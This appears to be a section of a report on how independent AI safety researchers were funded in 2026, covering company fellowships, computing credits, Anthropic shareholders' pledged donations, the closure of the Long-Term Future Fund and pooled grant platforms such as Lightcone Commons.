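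Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship don't need a university or a fiscal sponsor, but they do need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows run an experimental project that fits Anthropic's research priorities, mostly using public models and tools, and are expected to publish the result. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that 80% of the first group had published a paper and 40% had joined the company full time.

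OpenAI followed with a paid fellowship. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives the dates as 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The fellowship was open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company, and OpenAI preferred technical work grounded in experiments. Its priorities included testing models for safety, overseeing AI agents and preventing serious misuse. Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July, so an applicant might have waited twelve weeks for a decision and another seven to start.

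These programmes fund people who have no institution, and they pay well. But a fellow is not quite an independent researcher. Fellows have something like a junior research job for a few months, and then they have to find another source of income.

### Computing credits

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) existing AI models. The company announced the offer on 24 August in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

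The company suggests several questions but invites others. One is whether training can make a model better at defending computer systems without making it equally better at attacking them. A researcher could fine-tune a model on defensive skills and measure how much both abilities change. The company also wants to know whether safeguards can survive deliberate attempts to train them away, and when training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Fine-tuning at scale is expensive, and the credits could pay for most of the research in these projects.

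Computing credits can pay only for computing. Joshua Clymer's LTFF grant for computing was only $1,500, so $50,000 in credits could fund many experiments by a researcher whose rent is already covered. The credits are worth nothing to a researcher without an income until another funder pays for their time, or to a theorist who doesn't run experiments.

### Fellowship, credit or stipend

An LTFF stipend, a fellowship and a credit grant might each cost a funder $50,000 and yet support quite different work.

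| | Stipend for one's own agenda | Supervised fellowship | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The researcher, if the funder agrees | The fellow and mentor, within the company's priorities | The researcher, within what the service can do |
| Pays living costs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervision | Only if the researcher arranges it | Regular, from company staff | None as a rule |
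| Usual length | Six months to a year | Four to six months | Until the credits run out |

The argument for fellowships is strongest for beginners. In Marius Hobbhahn's sketch of a typical grant, obstacles derail a newcomer. A mentor could warn beginners about these obstacles early, or suggest a better problem. Fellows also leave with a reference from someone well known in the field, which the LTFF's managers valued.

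Stipends make more sense for researchers whose work no company wants to supervise. Anthropic's fellowship suits experiments that can produce a paper within months, but not a long mathematical programme like Vanessa Kosoy's, for which a supervisor would be hard to find. Stipends can also fund a second attempt at a problem that a company is studying, as they did with Logan Smith's work on interpretable features.

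Credits are attractive mainly because they are cheap for the company, which gives away capacity on its own machines instead of cash. They also leave the researcher free to choose colleagues, hours and, within limits, the research question. Many experimental researchers would be better served by a small stipend and a large credit grant together than by either alone. But by the autumn of 2026, computing had become fairly easy to get, and the LTFF, which had paid many of the stipends, had closed.

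### Depending on the companies

Alignment researchers often study the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, and some of their findings embarrass those companies. A researcher who depends on one of them for income may soften a criticism or avoid a subject without being asked. The hope of a job can have the same effect. When 40% of a fellowship's first group go on to work for the sponsor, the other fellows have presumably considered working there too.

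A company can also influence the field by choosing what to pay for. If most of the money is for experiments on current language models, people will do those experiments, and fewer will ask whether the company's whole approach is mistaken. OpenAI seemed to recognise this when it announced its gift to the Alignment Project, writing that research outside the companies would be especially important if today's dominant methods failed to scale as expected.

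The main safeguard was to leave funding decisions to UK AISI. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that experts had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. That promise is believable for this round because the money arrived after the reviewers had done most of their work. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant.

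UK AISI's general rules are looser. It says each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were members from the start. The rules would have allowed either company to refuse to fund a project it disliked, though that does not mean either did. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the project gets a free licence to use it. UK AISI left restrictions on publication to be settled case by case, depending on the funder. A researcher planning to criticise one of the sponsors would want any restrictions agreed in writing before starting.

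The AI Safety Fund lost one of its protections against company influence after the Meridian Institute, the outside non-profit that ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies created, took over and now manages a fund for research on their products. The recipients announced in December 2025 include groups that test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around safeguards, so the fund still supports work that could make its sponsors uncomfortable. Those groups also have other donors and could probably survive without the Forum's money.

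An independent researcher usually has less protection, because one grant may be their whole income. Taking credits from a company and living expenses from another funder would reduce the risk, since a researcher who lost the credits could still cover their living expenses. Charitable money is also partly tied to the industry, given Austin Chen's doubts about Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth. By 2026, some of the largest new donors to AI safety owned shares in Anthropic.

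## Anthropic shareholders as donors, 2021 to December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By then, its co-founders and staff had promised far more to charity than AI safety had ever received. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts total philanthropic spending on the field at under $5 billion by mid-2026. But two weeks after the listing, most of the promised money was still in shares that their owners could neither sell nor give away.

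### Who has promised what

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, outlined the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it in its stock market filing that October. The co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The filing calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, so a co-founder could back out without breaching a contract. Each co-founder can choose when to give, to whom, and whether to use a charity, a foundation or a donor-advised fund.

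Shares that staff have already put into donor-advised funds are much more firmly committed, because these gifts are irrevocable. Anthropic adds its own shares to these gifts. The employee recommends grants, but the charity that runs the account makes the final decision.

Staff can also give away whatever else they own. Some have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. That pledge is not legally binding either. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell among the signatories.

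In October 2026 Anthropic announced another source of funding, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes it as a company wholly owned by Anthropic that holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, or 5% of the total. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share. The fund could support non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups. Its aims include helping workers affected by AI, but it is not obvious that alignment researchers would qualify for support.

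The table values each source at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 | How binding | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable | Each co-founder |
| Staff shares pledged under the matching programme, with the match | about $66 billion | Irrevocable once in a donor-advised fund | The employee, subject to the charity running the account |
| Other gifts by staff | unknown | Not binding | The employee |
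| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for grants | Anthropic |

The $66 billion is an estimate of what staff have pledged plus what the company would add. Only part of it may have reached a donor-advised fund.

### How the match works

Anthropic matches share donations 3:1 for longer-serving employees and 1:1 for newer ones. A donation of $1 million in shares therefore provides $4 million for charity when it comes from a longer-serving employee and $2 million when it comes from a newer one. Anthropic's careers page once advertised the 1:1 match on up to 25% of an employee's equity grant.

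Because the company matches donations in shares, the value of a gift changes with the share price. If an early employee donated 10,000 shares and Anthropic added 30,000, the 40,000 shares would have been worth $3.32 million at the offer price, $3.89 million at the end of the first day's trading and $3.51 million two trading days later. The $380,000 lost over those two days would have paid for ten grants of the LTFF's average size. Fortune put the shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which would make the gift worth $4.8 million.

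About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion at a share price of $95. If both figures are right, about $15 billion of the pledges must be on the 3:1 terms and $8 billion on the 1:1 terms. Longer-serving employees would then have a say over $60 billion of the combined $76 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees when it listed and far fewer in its early years, so a fairly small group will probably direct most of this money.

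Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the company issues new shares to pay for it. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

### From shares to a researcher's bank account

Shares in a private company are hard to turn into grants because few people are allowed to buy them. In February 2026, shortly after investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Sales may have fallen well short of that limit. Transformer wrote that buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees who wanted to sell, since many thought the company was worth more. Even employees who mean to give everything away have a reason to wait if they expect the price to rise.

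Shareholders who kept their shares did well. The value of the co-founders' pledge rose from about $38 billion at the February valuation to $112 billion at the offer price nine months later, but the increase came too late to help researchers who needed grants that spring.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November, but most holders are bound by a lock-up, which bars them from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about the middle of May 2027. The lock-up could end earlier once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they can sell some shares after about 180 days. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story.

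A donor-advised fund that receives shares normally has to sell them before it can make grants, and the donor can then wait as long as they like to give the money away. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the fund providers Anthropic works with, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier technology donors did. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees reasons for them to hurry, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

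Choosing whom to fund is also difficult. As with Tallinn's grants, an independent researcher generally needs a fiscal sponsor or has to apply to a charity that makes small grants. An employee with a demanding job has little time to look for researchers. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people in this position often know little about the problems they want to help with.

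Many will therefore ask an adviser. Coefficient Giving welcomes donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year and has set up cause-specific funds they can join. One of its grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organization was already advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help, and several groups have started new funds hoping to attract money from Anthropic shareholders.

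A donor's choice of adviser could matter more to an independent researcher than Anthropic's share price. With $4 million, the early employee in the example above could make about 105 grants of the LTFF's average size, compared with the 141 that the LTFF paid in the eleven months to March 2024. But at the LTFF's acceptance rate in those months, making that many grants would mean reading nearly 550 applications. An adviser could place the whole sum with one or two research organisations with much less work.

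### What had reached anyone by early December 2026

At the start of December, staff could give from their salaries, the proceeds of the February sale and the small part of their shares that the lock-up did not cover. Any cash already in donor-advised funds was also available. Most of the staff's shares and nearly all of the co-founders' shares were still unavailable.

Anthropic itself was giving cash, mostly for purposes other than alignment research. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at non-profits. Anthropic also promised $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic's main direct offer to individual alignment researchers was still its fellowship.

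Much of what is publicly known about gifts by staff concerns politics. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, according to Transformer. The company itself gave $40 million that year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The day after the listing, the US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon give to a government savings programme for children.

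Documented gifts to small alignment projects are much harder to find. Some gifts may have gone undocumented, since donors can recommend grants from these accounts anonymously and most people do not announce their gifts. But there is no good evidence that Anthropic's staff were replacing the LTFF's grants by the end of the year.

Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a great deal of money is coming, a donation made before it arrives is worth more than one made afterwards. Suppose a small fund has $5 million this year and expects $25 million next year. Another $500,000 would increase its budget by 10% now but by only 2% next year. The argument is especially strong for people living on grants. A research organisation with reserves can wait for the spring of 2027, but a researcher whose grant ended in the summer of 2026 has probably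 had to take a job.

### How much might arrive each year

The best-known forecast is by Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that AI would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. The lower figure comes from three sources:

| Source | Main assumption | Charitable assets |
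|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns 26% of OpenAI, worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Give 80% of their roughly 13% of Anthropic, worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | A pool of promised shares | $60 billion |

These add up to about $370 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of it annually, they would give about $37 billion a year. For comparison, Americans gave about $617 billion to all charities in 2025.

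According to Anthropic's later filing, the co-founders held 1.69 billion shares, about 10% of the company, which was less than Ransohoff had assumed. But by the listing Anthropic was worth two-thirds more than in her calculation, so their pledge was still worth more than she had expected.

The staff's share is less certain. Another model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, used only $10.9 billion. TechCrunch's figure of $76 billion includes the match and assumes a much higher share price than either forecast does. At a valuation of $900 billion, it would be about $40 billion, closer to Ransohoff's figure than to $10.9 billion.

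The two forecasts differ mainly in what they measure. Ransohoff estimated what donors intend to give across all causes. The rival model estimated how much of their wealth the owners could sell, how much they would move into charitable accounts or foundations, how much those would pay out each year, and what share would go to AI safety strictly defined. Its result was $6.84 billion a year, less than a fifth of Ransohoff's lower figure, with most of the cash arriving from 2028. This main result counts only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's co-founders, so gifts from staff would be additional and might well arrive sooner.

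Even $6.84 billion a year would be more than donors had spent on AI safety in the field's whole history. 80,000 Hours thinks close to $5 billion a year is possible if Ransohoff is right. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts that these donors might spend about 10% a year but argues that the range of possible outcomes is far wider than a single figure suggests, because so much depends on the value of two companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) also tied the money to two stock market listings, of which Anthropic's has now taken place.

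How much of the money will go to AI safety is mostly guesswork, because the co-founders have not said which causes they will support. In his January essay, Amodei presented the pledge as a response to the danger that AI would concentrate wealth, so he might fund work on poverty or jobs before alignment. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for money from Anthropic's staff. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

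The share for individuals could be smaller still. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, researchers named on alignment grants were due to receive about 1% of the money. One percent of $6.84 billion would be $68 million a year, more than seven times what the LTFF spent in the year to March 2023. So independent researchers could receive a lot of money even if donors and their advisers continue to prefer organisations, but it would have to come through someone prepared to make hundreds of small grants.

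### Many donors, one share price

Oliver Habryka had long wanted researchers to have a source of money that did not depend on Good Ventures, and Anthropic's staff could provide one. Roughly 2,600 employees take part in the matching programme. Any of them can fund a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down, and they don't have to consider how a grant might affect Dustin Moskovitz's reputation.

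Their wealth depends on Anthropic, and the older donors also have ties to the company. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was another early investor. AsiaOne reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes a conflict of interest, but a fall in the share price would still reduce the money available for grants.

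Austin Chen of Manifund wrote a list of questions about this for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026, then collected comments from about five people. His first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low". This commenter had received an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested getting a proper forecast from AI systems, which now forecast better than people do. Chen published the answers in November without settling on a number.

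An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and the staff's shares and match from $66 billion to $13 billion. Both would still be larger than everything spent on AI safety so far. But in the short term, several donors would become poorer at once, just after organisations had hired in expectation of growth, and those organisations would compete for what was left. A similar shortage in 2022 and 2023 led the LTFF to raise its bar, and beginners and other borderline applicants lost out. The co-founders could also revoke their pledges, though shares already in donor-advised funds would stay there.

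The commenters were less sure how much a crash would matter for AI safety. One suggested that money would be worth much less in such a world, and another thought a crash would make it less likely that AI systems would soon be improving themselves. Chen thought this was probably right unless the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case the danger would remain after many of the donors had lost their money. Another commenter said some Anthropic employees believed that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, which would leave few rich donors elsewhere to take over.

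Researchers who remember FTX have some reason to be less worried this time. Anthropic sells a product and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Kaufman pointed out that charities could keep donations from employees who had earned their shares honestly, even if the company later collapsed. That would protect a researcher who had already received a grant, but not one who had left a job because a donor promised to give after the lock-up.

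### Judging one's own employer

Many of Anthropic's staff know alignment research well, and some do it themselves. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about staff using the money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. An employee who studies the inner workings of language models could have judged Logan Smith's work on interpretable features without a reference or a long application. Good regrantors have the same advantage, which could help researchers whose proposals are too technical for a general grantmaker.

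But these donors also own part of a company that alignment researchers may need to criticise. In March 2026, before most Anthropic staff could sell many shares, Transformer predicted that the donors would favour safety tests, alignment research and moderate proposals for regulation. It expected them to give little to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI development. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which hopes to advise the same donors. If the prediction is right, a researcher who wants to improve oversight of Claude will find it easier to raise money than one who thinks Anthropic should not be building such models.

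Giving away nearly all their shares would not entirely remove the co-founders' conflict of interest, because they could still help run the company that a grantee is studying. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua explains that each can keep a part in that control by retaining only 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

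Some organisations already restrict donations of this kind. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees when Transformer asked.

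Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision in February 2026, noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing, and that many of them moved in the same social circles.

Independent researchers find it harder to refuse a grant, and they may not know they have a conflict to disclose. Someone paid through a donor-advised fund might never learn that the money came from an Anthropic employee. A fund that pooled many donors' money and chose grants itself would partly separate researchers from donors, provided the donors had no say over individual grants.

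Pooling the money would reduce the variety that made these donors attractive. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it held too large a share of AI safety funding and wanted other funders to "correct our blind spots". If most of Anthropic's staff donate through Coefficient Giving, researchers will have hardly any new funders to apply to, even with thousands of new donors.

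## The Long-Term Future Fund closes, 2026

On 11 August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading three months later. Since 2017, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. About half of that money went out between January 2022 and March 2024.

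Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. His reasons had more to do with the managers and the fund's host than with money. The fund still had about $3.7 million, and he knew that AI company employees were preparing to give away billions. He was speaking only for himself, and warned that the other managers might disagree with parts of his explanation.

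### Other funders and other work

Few other funders had made grants in AI safety when the LTFF started. By 2026, Parikh wrote, several had set up large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and building the field, and the LTFF's managers regularly advised new funders. Funding options had grown less for people without an employer than for the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving's career grants overlapped with the LTFF's training grants, but most of the large research programmes paid institutions. Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction.

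His second reason was that the managers had better uses for their time. The LTFF had chosen to rely on people who spent most of the week on research, policy or running organisations. Parikh thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with such work and rarely know a subject well enough to back an idea that others overlook or look down on. Their past commitments also make it harder to change direction. He thought the field needed people who could spot what everyone else was missing and act on it more than it needed extra hours for reading applications.

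But the LTFF still needed people to read applications. Based on its acceptance rate, it received roughly 65 a month in the eleven months to March 2024, and most of the people judging them had other jobs. Parikh conceded that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. Meanwhile, the managers had found projects that seemed more valuable to them, such as Oliver Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

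Habryka is more critical of full-time grantmaking than Parikh is. In a conversation that Austin Chen published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said that specialist grantmakers are badly hurt by not experiencing things for themselves. He thought Open Philanthropy had stayed on course only because many of its staff once split their time between research and grants, and published their ideas.

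The objection is most convincing for a proposal like Vanessa Kosoy's, which few people could assess. It matters less for a student with a strong reference who wants $7,500 for four months of study and mainly needs a quick answer. Part-time managers had not always replied quickly. In 2023, at least one applicant waited four months without a reply.

### Why a person is harder to pay than a charity

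Parikh's third reason was that many of the grants that excited him most also created the most risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that by then housed EA Funds and carried the legal risk of its grants. His examples were grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy or advocacy. Some grants could also have damaged CEA's reputation.

He did not say which laws caused the trouble, but American tax rules show the basic problem. A charity that receives a grant has a legal duty to spend its money on charitable purposes, while a researcher has no such duty and will spend most of a stipend on rent and food. The grantmaker therefore has to establish that the research is charitable and that the money supports it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long allowed charities to pay individuals on "a true charitable basis". Its *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) adds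 that charities should record each recipient's name and address, the amount and the purpose.

Private foundations face stricter rules. According to the IRS, many of them gave money to individuals before 1969 without adequate means of controlling how people spent it or recovering what they misused. Congress responded by taxing grants to individuals unless the foundation meets certain conditions, including choosing recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* describes a trust that failed this test because its scholarships favoured the founder's relatives.

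Donor-advised funds have the least freedom to pay individuals, which is one reason SFF does so indirectly. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes any payment from a donor-advised fund to a "natural person", even for a charitable purpose, and a fund manager who agreed to the payment can owe up to $10,000 in tax as well. A fund like the LTFF can take the donor's money and pay the researcher itself, but its host takes on the legal work. Small grants take as much legal work as large ones, just as they take as much work to evaluate, and an unusual project or a recipient abroad can make the legal work take longer.

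Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes one way of handling this. Staff decide whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship. Otherwise, a separate company can sign a contract with the researcher, though some donors can pay only for charitable work. Even so, Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India, so a researcher in Bangalore might persuade every evaluator and still be unable to receive the grant.

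The legal difficulties affected which projects the LTFF considered. Parikh wrote that he had begun "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Applicants who lost out for this reason may never have known it, and the effect would not be visible in the fund's acceptance rates.

The LTFF paid hundreds of individuals, and Parikh said that most of its grants were well within what CEA could do. The most difficult grants were probably those that were unusual in more than one way, such as a payment to an individual for something close to political advocacy. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. The LTFF's successor, which CEA also houses, can still make such grants. Parikh understood that CEA and EA Funds were trying to make the process easier.

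### Dividing the remaining money

The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, which would pay for about 74 grants of the LTFF's average size. They planned to spend it on existing applications and through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They had also sent most of their applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh said this split meant the managers would not have to lower their bar much to spend the money.

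Habryka was on both sides of this arrangement, as an LTFF manager and as head of the organisation that runs Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its 5% fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter approved but thought the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, the people choosing the grants will often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients. The commenter considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

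The closure also left some small donors' money with nowhere obvious to go. Giving What We Can, the charity behind the 10% pledge, runs a pooled fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Since 2023 it had passed donations to this fund on to the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can said that donations received before October 2026 would still go to the two funds for their final rounds. It had approached eight possible evaluators about guiding later donations, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for review. At least some donations from October onwards will therefore wait until Giving What We Can finishes more reviews in early 2027.

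### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh did not want to hand the LTFF's name to new people, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular managers. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full time, with Parikh as an adviser. Lundin was hiring a second grantmaker at the launch.

Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects can apply to the fund at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says that grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and that few will exceed $300,000. The fund supports technical research, policy work and training for researchers. It also considers work on digital minds, which Good Ventures would not fund in 2024. Unlike the LTFF, it supports biosecurity and nuclear projects only if they involve AI.

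Joseph Bloom's $50,000 for six months of interpretability research would easily fit these terms, though Joshua Clymer's $1,500 for computing would be unusually small. At first, the budget was the tighter limit. The seed grant would cover about 24 grants of the LTFF's average size, or six of $150,000. At its 2023–24 pace, the LTFF would have spent that money in less than two months. Lundin was looking for more donors and thought the field could use several times as much.

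He begins his case for the fund with the expected wave of AI wealth, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate. Only organisations that hire people and run projects can spend large sums well, and he thinks there are too few of them. The field has plenty of courses and fellowships but much less support for starting an organisation. Good founders are rare, but more people would try if they did not have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. EA Funds suggests that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Larger funders can then support the projects that succeed.

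This reasoning disadvantages people who want to do research without founding an organisation. If the aim is to create organisations that can absorb more money, a grant succeeds when its recipient later needs a much bigger one. A researcher who does excellent work on the theory of agency with a $60,000 grant may want only another $60,000 the following year. The fund's rules allow that application, but Lundin's argument would favour an equally promising plan for a new organisation.

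Other parts of his case apply equally to lone researchers, who may also take a safer job or start a PhD if money comes too late. Lundin also prefers open applications because they turn up projects that no funder would have thought to request, and much independent research begins that way.

Organisations are also probably not the only thing in short supply. Chen said that when money is plentiful, organisations, projects, people and good ideas are scarce. Someone working alone can supply at least the last two. In the same conversation, Habryka said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field. By the same logic, a year or two of independent research might prepare some future founders better than an early grant to start an organisation.

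The LTFF supported both new organisations and individual researchers. It gave $195,000 to Jessica Rumbelow to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability research organisation, and $12,321 to Alan Chan for a four-month research visit to Cambridge. The ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists both grants. Other funders are now putting more money into founding organisations. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* invites proposals by 18 December 2026 from incubators that launch and grow organisations. If the Transformative AI Fund also uses most of its grants to found organisations, it will leave much of the LTFF's old role unfilled.

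Its reports should show whether that is happening. The team promised to publish one every quarter and asked people to judge the fund by them. Each would give figures by subject and grant size and explain some decisions. The first was due before the end of 2026 but does not seem to have appeared by early December. Applicants' accounts are also hard to find. Lundin would not promise a response time until he was sure the team could meet it, and he warned of delays in the first few months.

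Giving What We Can reviewed the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but does not extend that conclusion to the new fund, which has new staff and a different remit. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, it treats the seed grant as a good sign, because the old managers could have spent the money themselves. The sign is modest, since Parikh advises the new fund and he and his colleagues kept three times as much to distribute themselves.

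### What the ARM Fund continues

Some of the LTFF's managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which they had set up in December 2023 for donors who worried about AI but did not necessarily share the LTFF's wider interest in the long-run future. *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) lists the fund's areas as technical research, policy and training for new researchers. For some time the two funds had roughly the same staff, but the ARM Fund more often sought out projects, for example in information security, while the LTFF mostly waited for applications.

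The ARM Fund can pay individuals, including people with no AI safety experience who show promise in other ways. Its managers are also willing to make a grant partly to learn whether an approach works. They gave the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk. While at the LTFF, they were the first to fund his videos, when other funders doubted the value of explaining the subject to the public. The videos later reached hundreds of thousands of people.

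Parikh is now the ARM Fund's managing director. Lightcone Infrastructure hosts the fund, according to the fundraising page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, so he and his colleagues no longer have to work within CEA's limits. American tax law still applies, but Lightcone may be willing to take on more of the difficult cases. The ARM Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, roughly as much as the LTFF.

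It is unclear how many independent researchers the ARM Fund has paid. In early 2026 its team was still preparing detailed announcements of its grants. In the meantime, the fund displayed six grants that its managers had made at the LTFF, including the $220,000 for Alexander Turner.

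## Shared grant platforms, 2026

The LTFF's managers planned to spend much of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where many donors read the same applications and share the cost of the grants they agree on. Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the platform in the summer of 2026. A smaller platform, grantmaking.ai, ran its first round at about the same time and made most of each application public. An independent researcher could now reach donors they had never heard of with one application. But many of those donors would rely on the same few people's opinions, so one bad impression could lose an applicant several grants.

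### How Lightcone Commons works

Applicants describe their work, their plans for the money and the people involved, along with some practical details. They can apply at any time and keep editing afterwards. An application that misses one quarterly round goes into the next. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied. Some applications come through a donor's own programme. For example, anyone who uses Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, which the organisation Ought sponsors, also enters the standard round.

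Lightcone's staff read each application first, rate it from one to five stars and tag it by subject. They also attach a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote the text. As in SFF's S-Process, evaluators then rank the projects and decide how much money each should get before further money would be better spent on another. Funders make a similar list, which can include evaluators as well as projects.

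Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder after a call with Habryka. Funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about ten to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about fifty to read applications and pick projects directly. Few new donors are likely to have fifty hours to spare, so most will probably rely on evaluators.

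Funders pay a 3% platform fee and 2% to the evaluator on top of each grant. A $60,000 grant costs the funder $63,000, of which $1,800 goes to Lightcone and $1,200 to the evaluator. Large funders pay less. The platform fee also covers payment paperwork, so researchers should not lose part of their grants to a fiscal sponsor's fee.

The evaluator's fee does little to encourage small grants. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 whether the grants go to two organisations or 33 researchers, though assessing 33 researchers takes far more reading. Funders who want small grants will have to choose evaluators who are willing to do that work.

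### Splitting the cost of a grant

When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in the round. Suppose funder A has $1 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while funder B has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 one to three, so A pays $25,000 and B pays $75,000. B then pays the last $50,000 alone.

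| | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take part | $25,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| A leaves | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| B leaves | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

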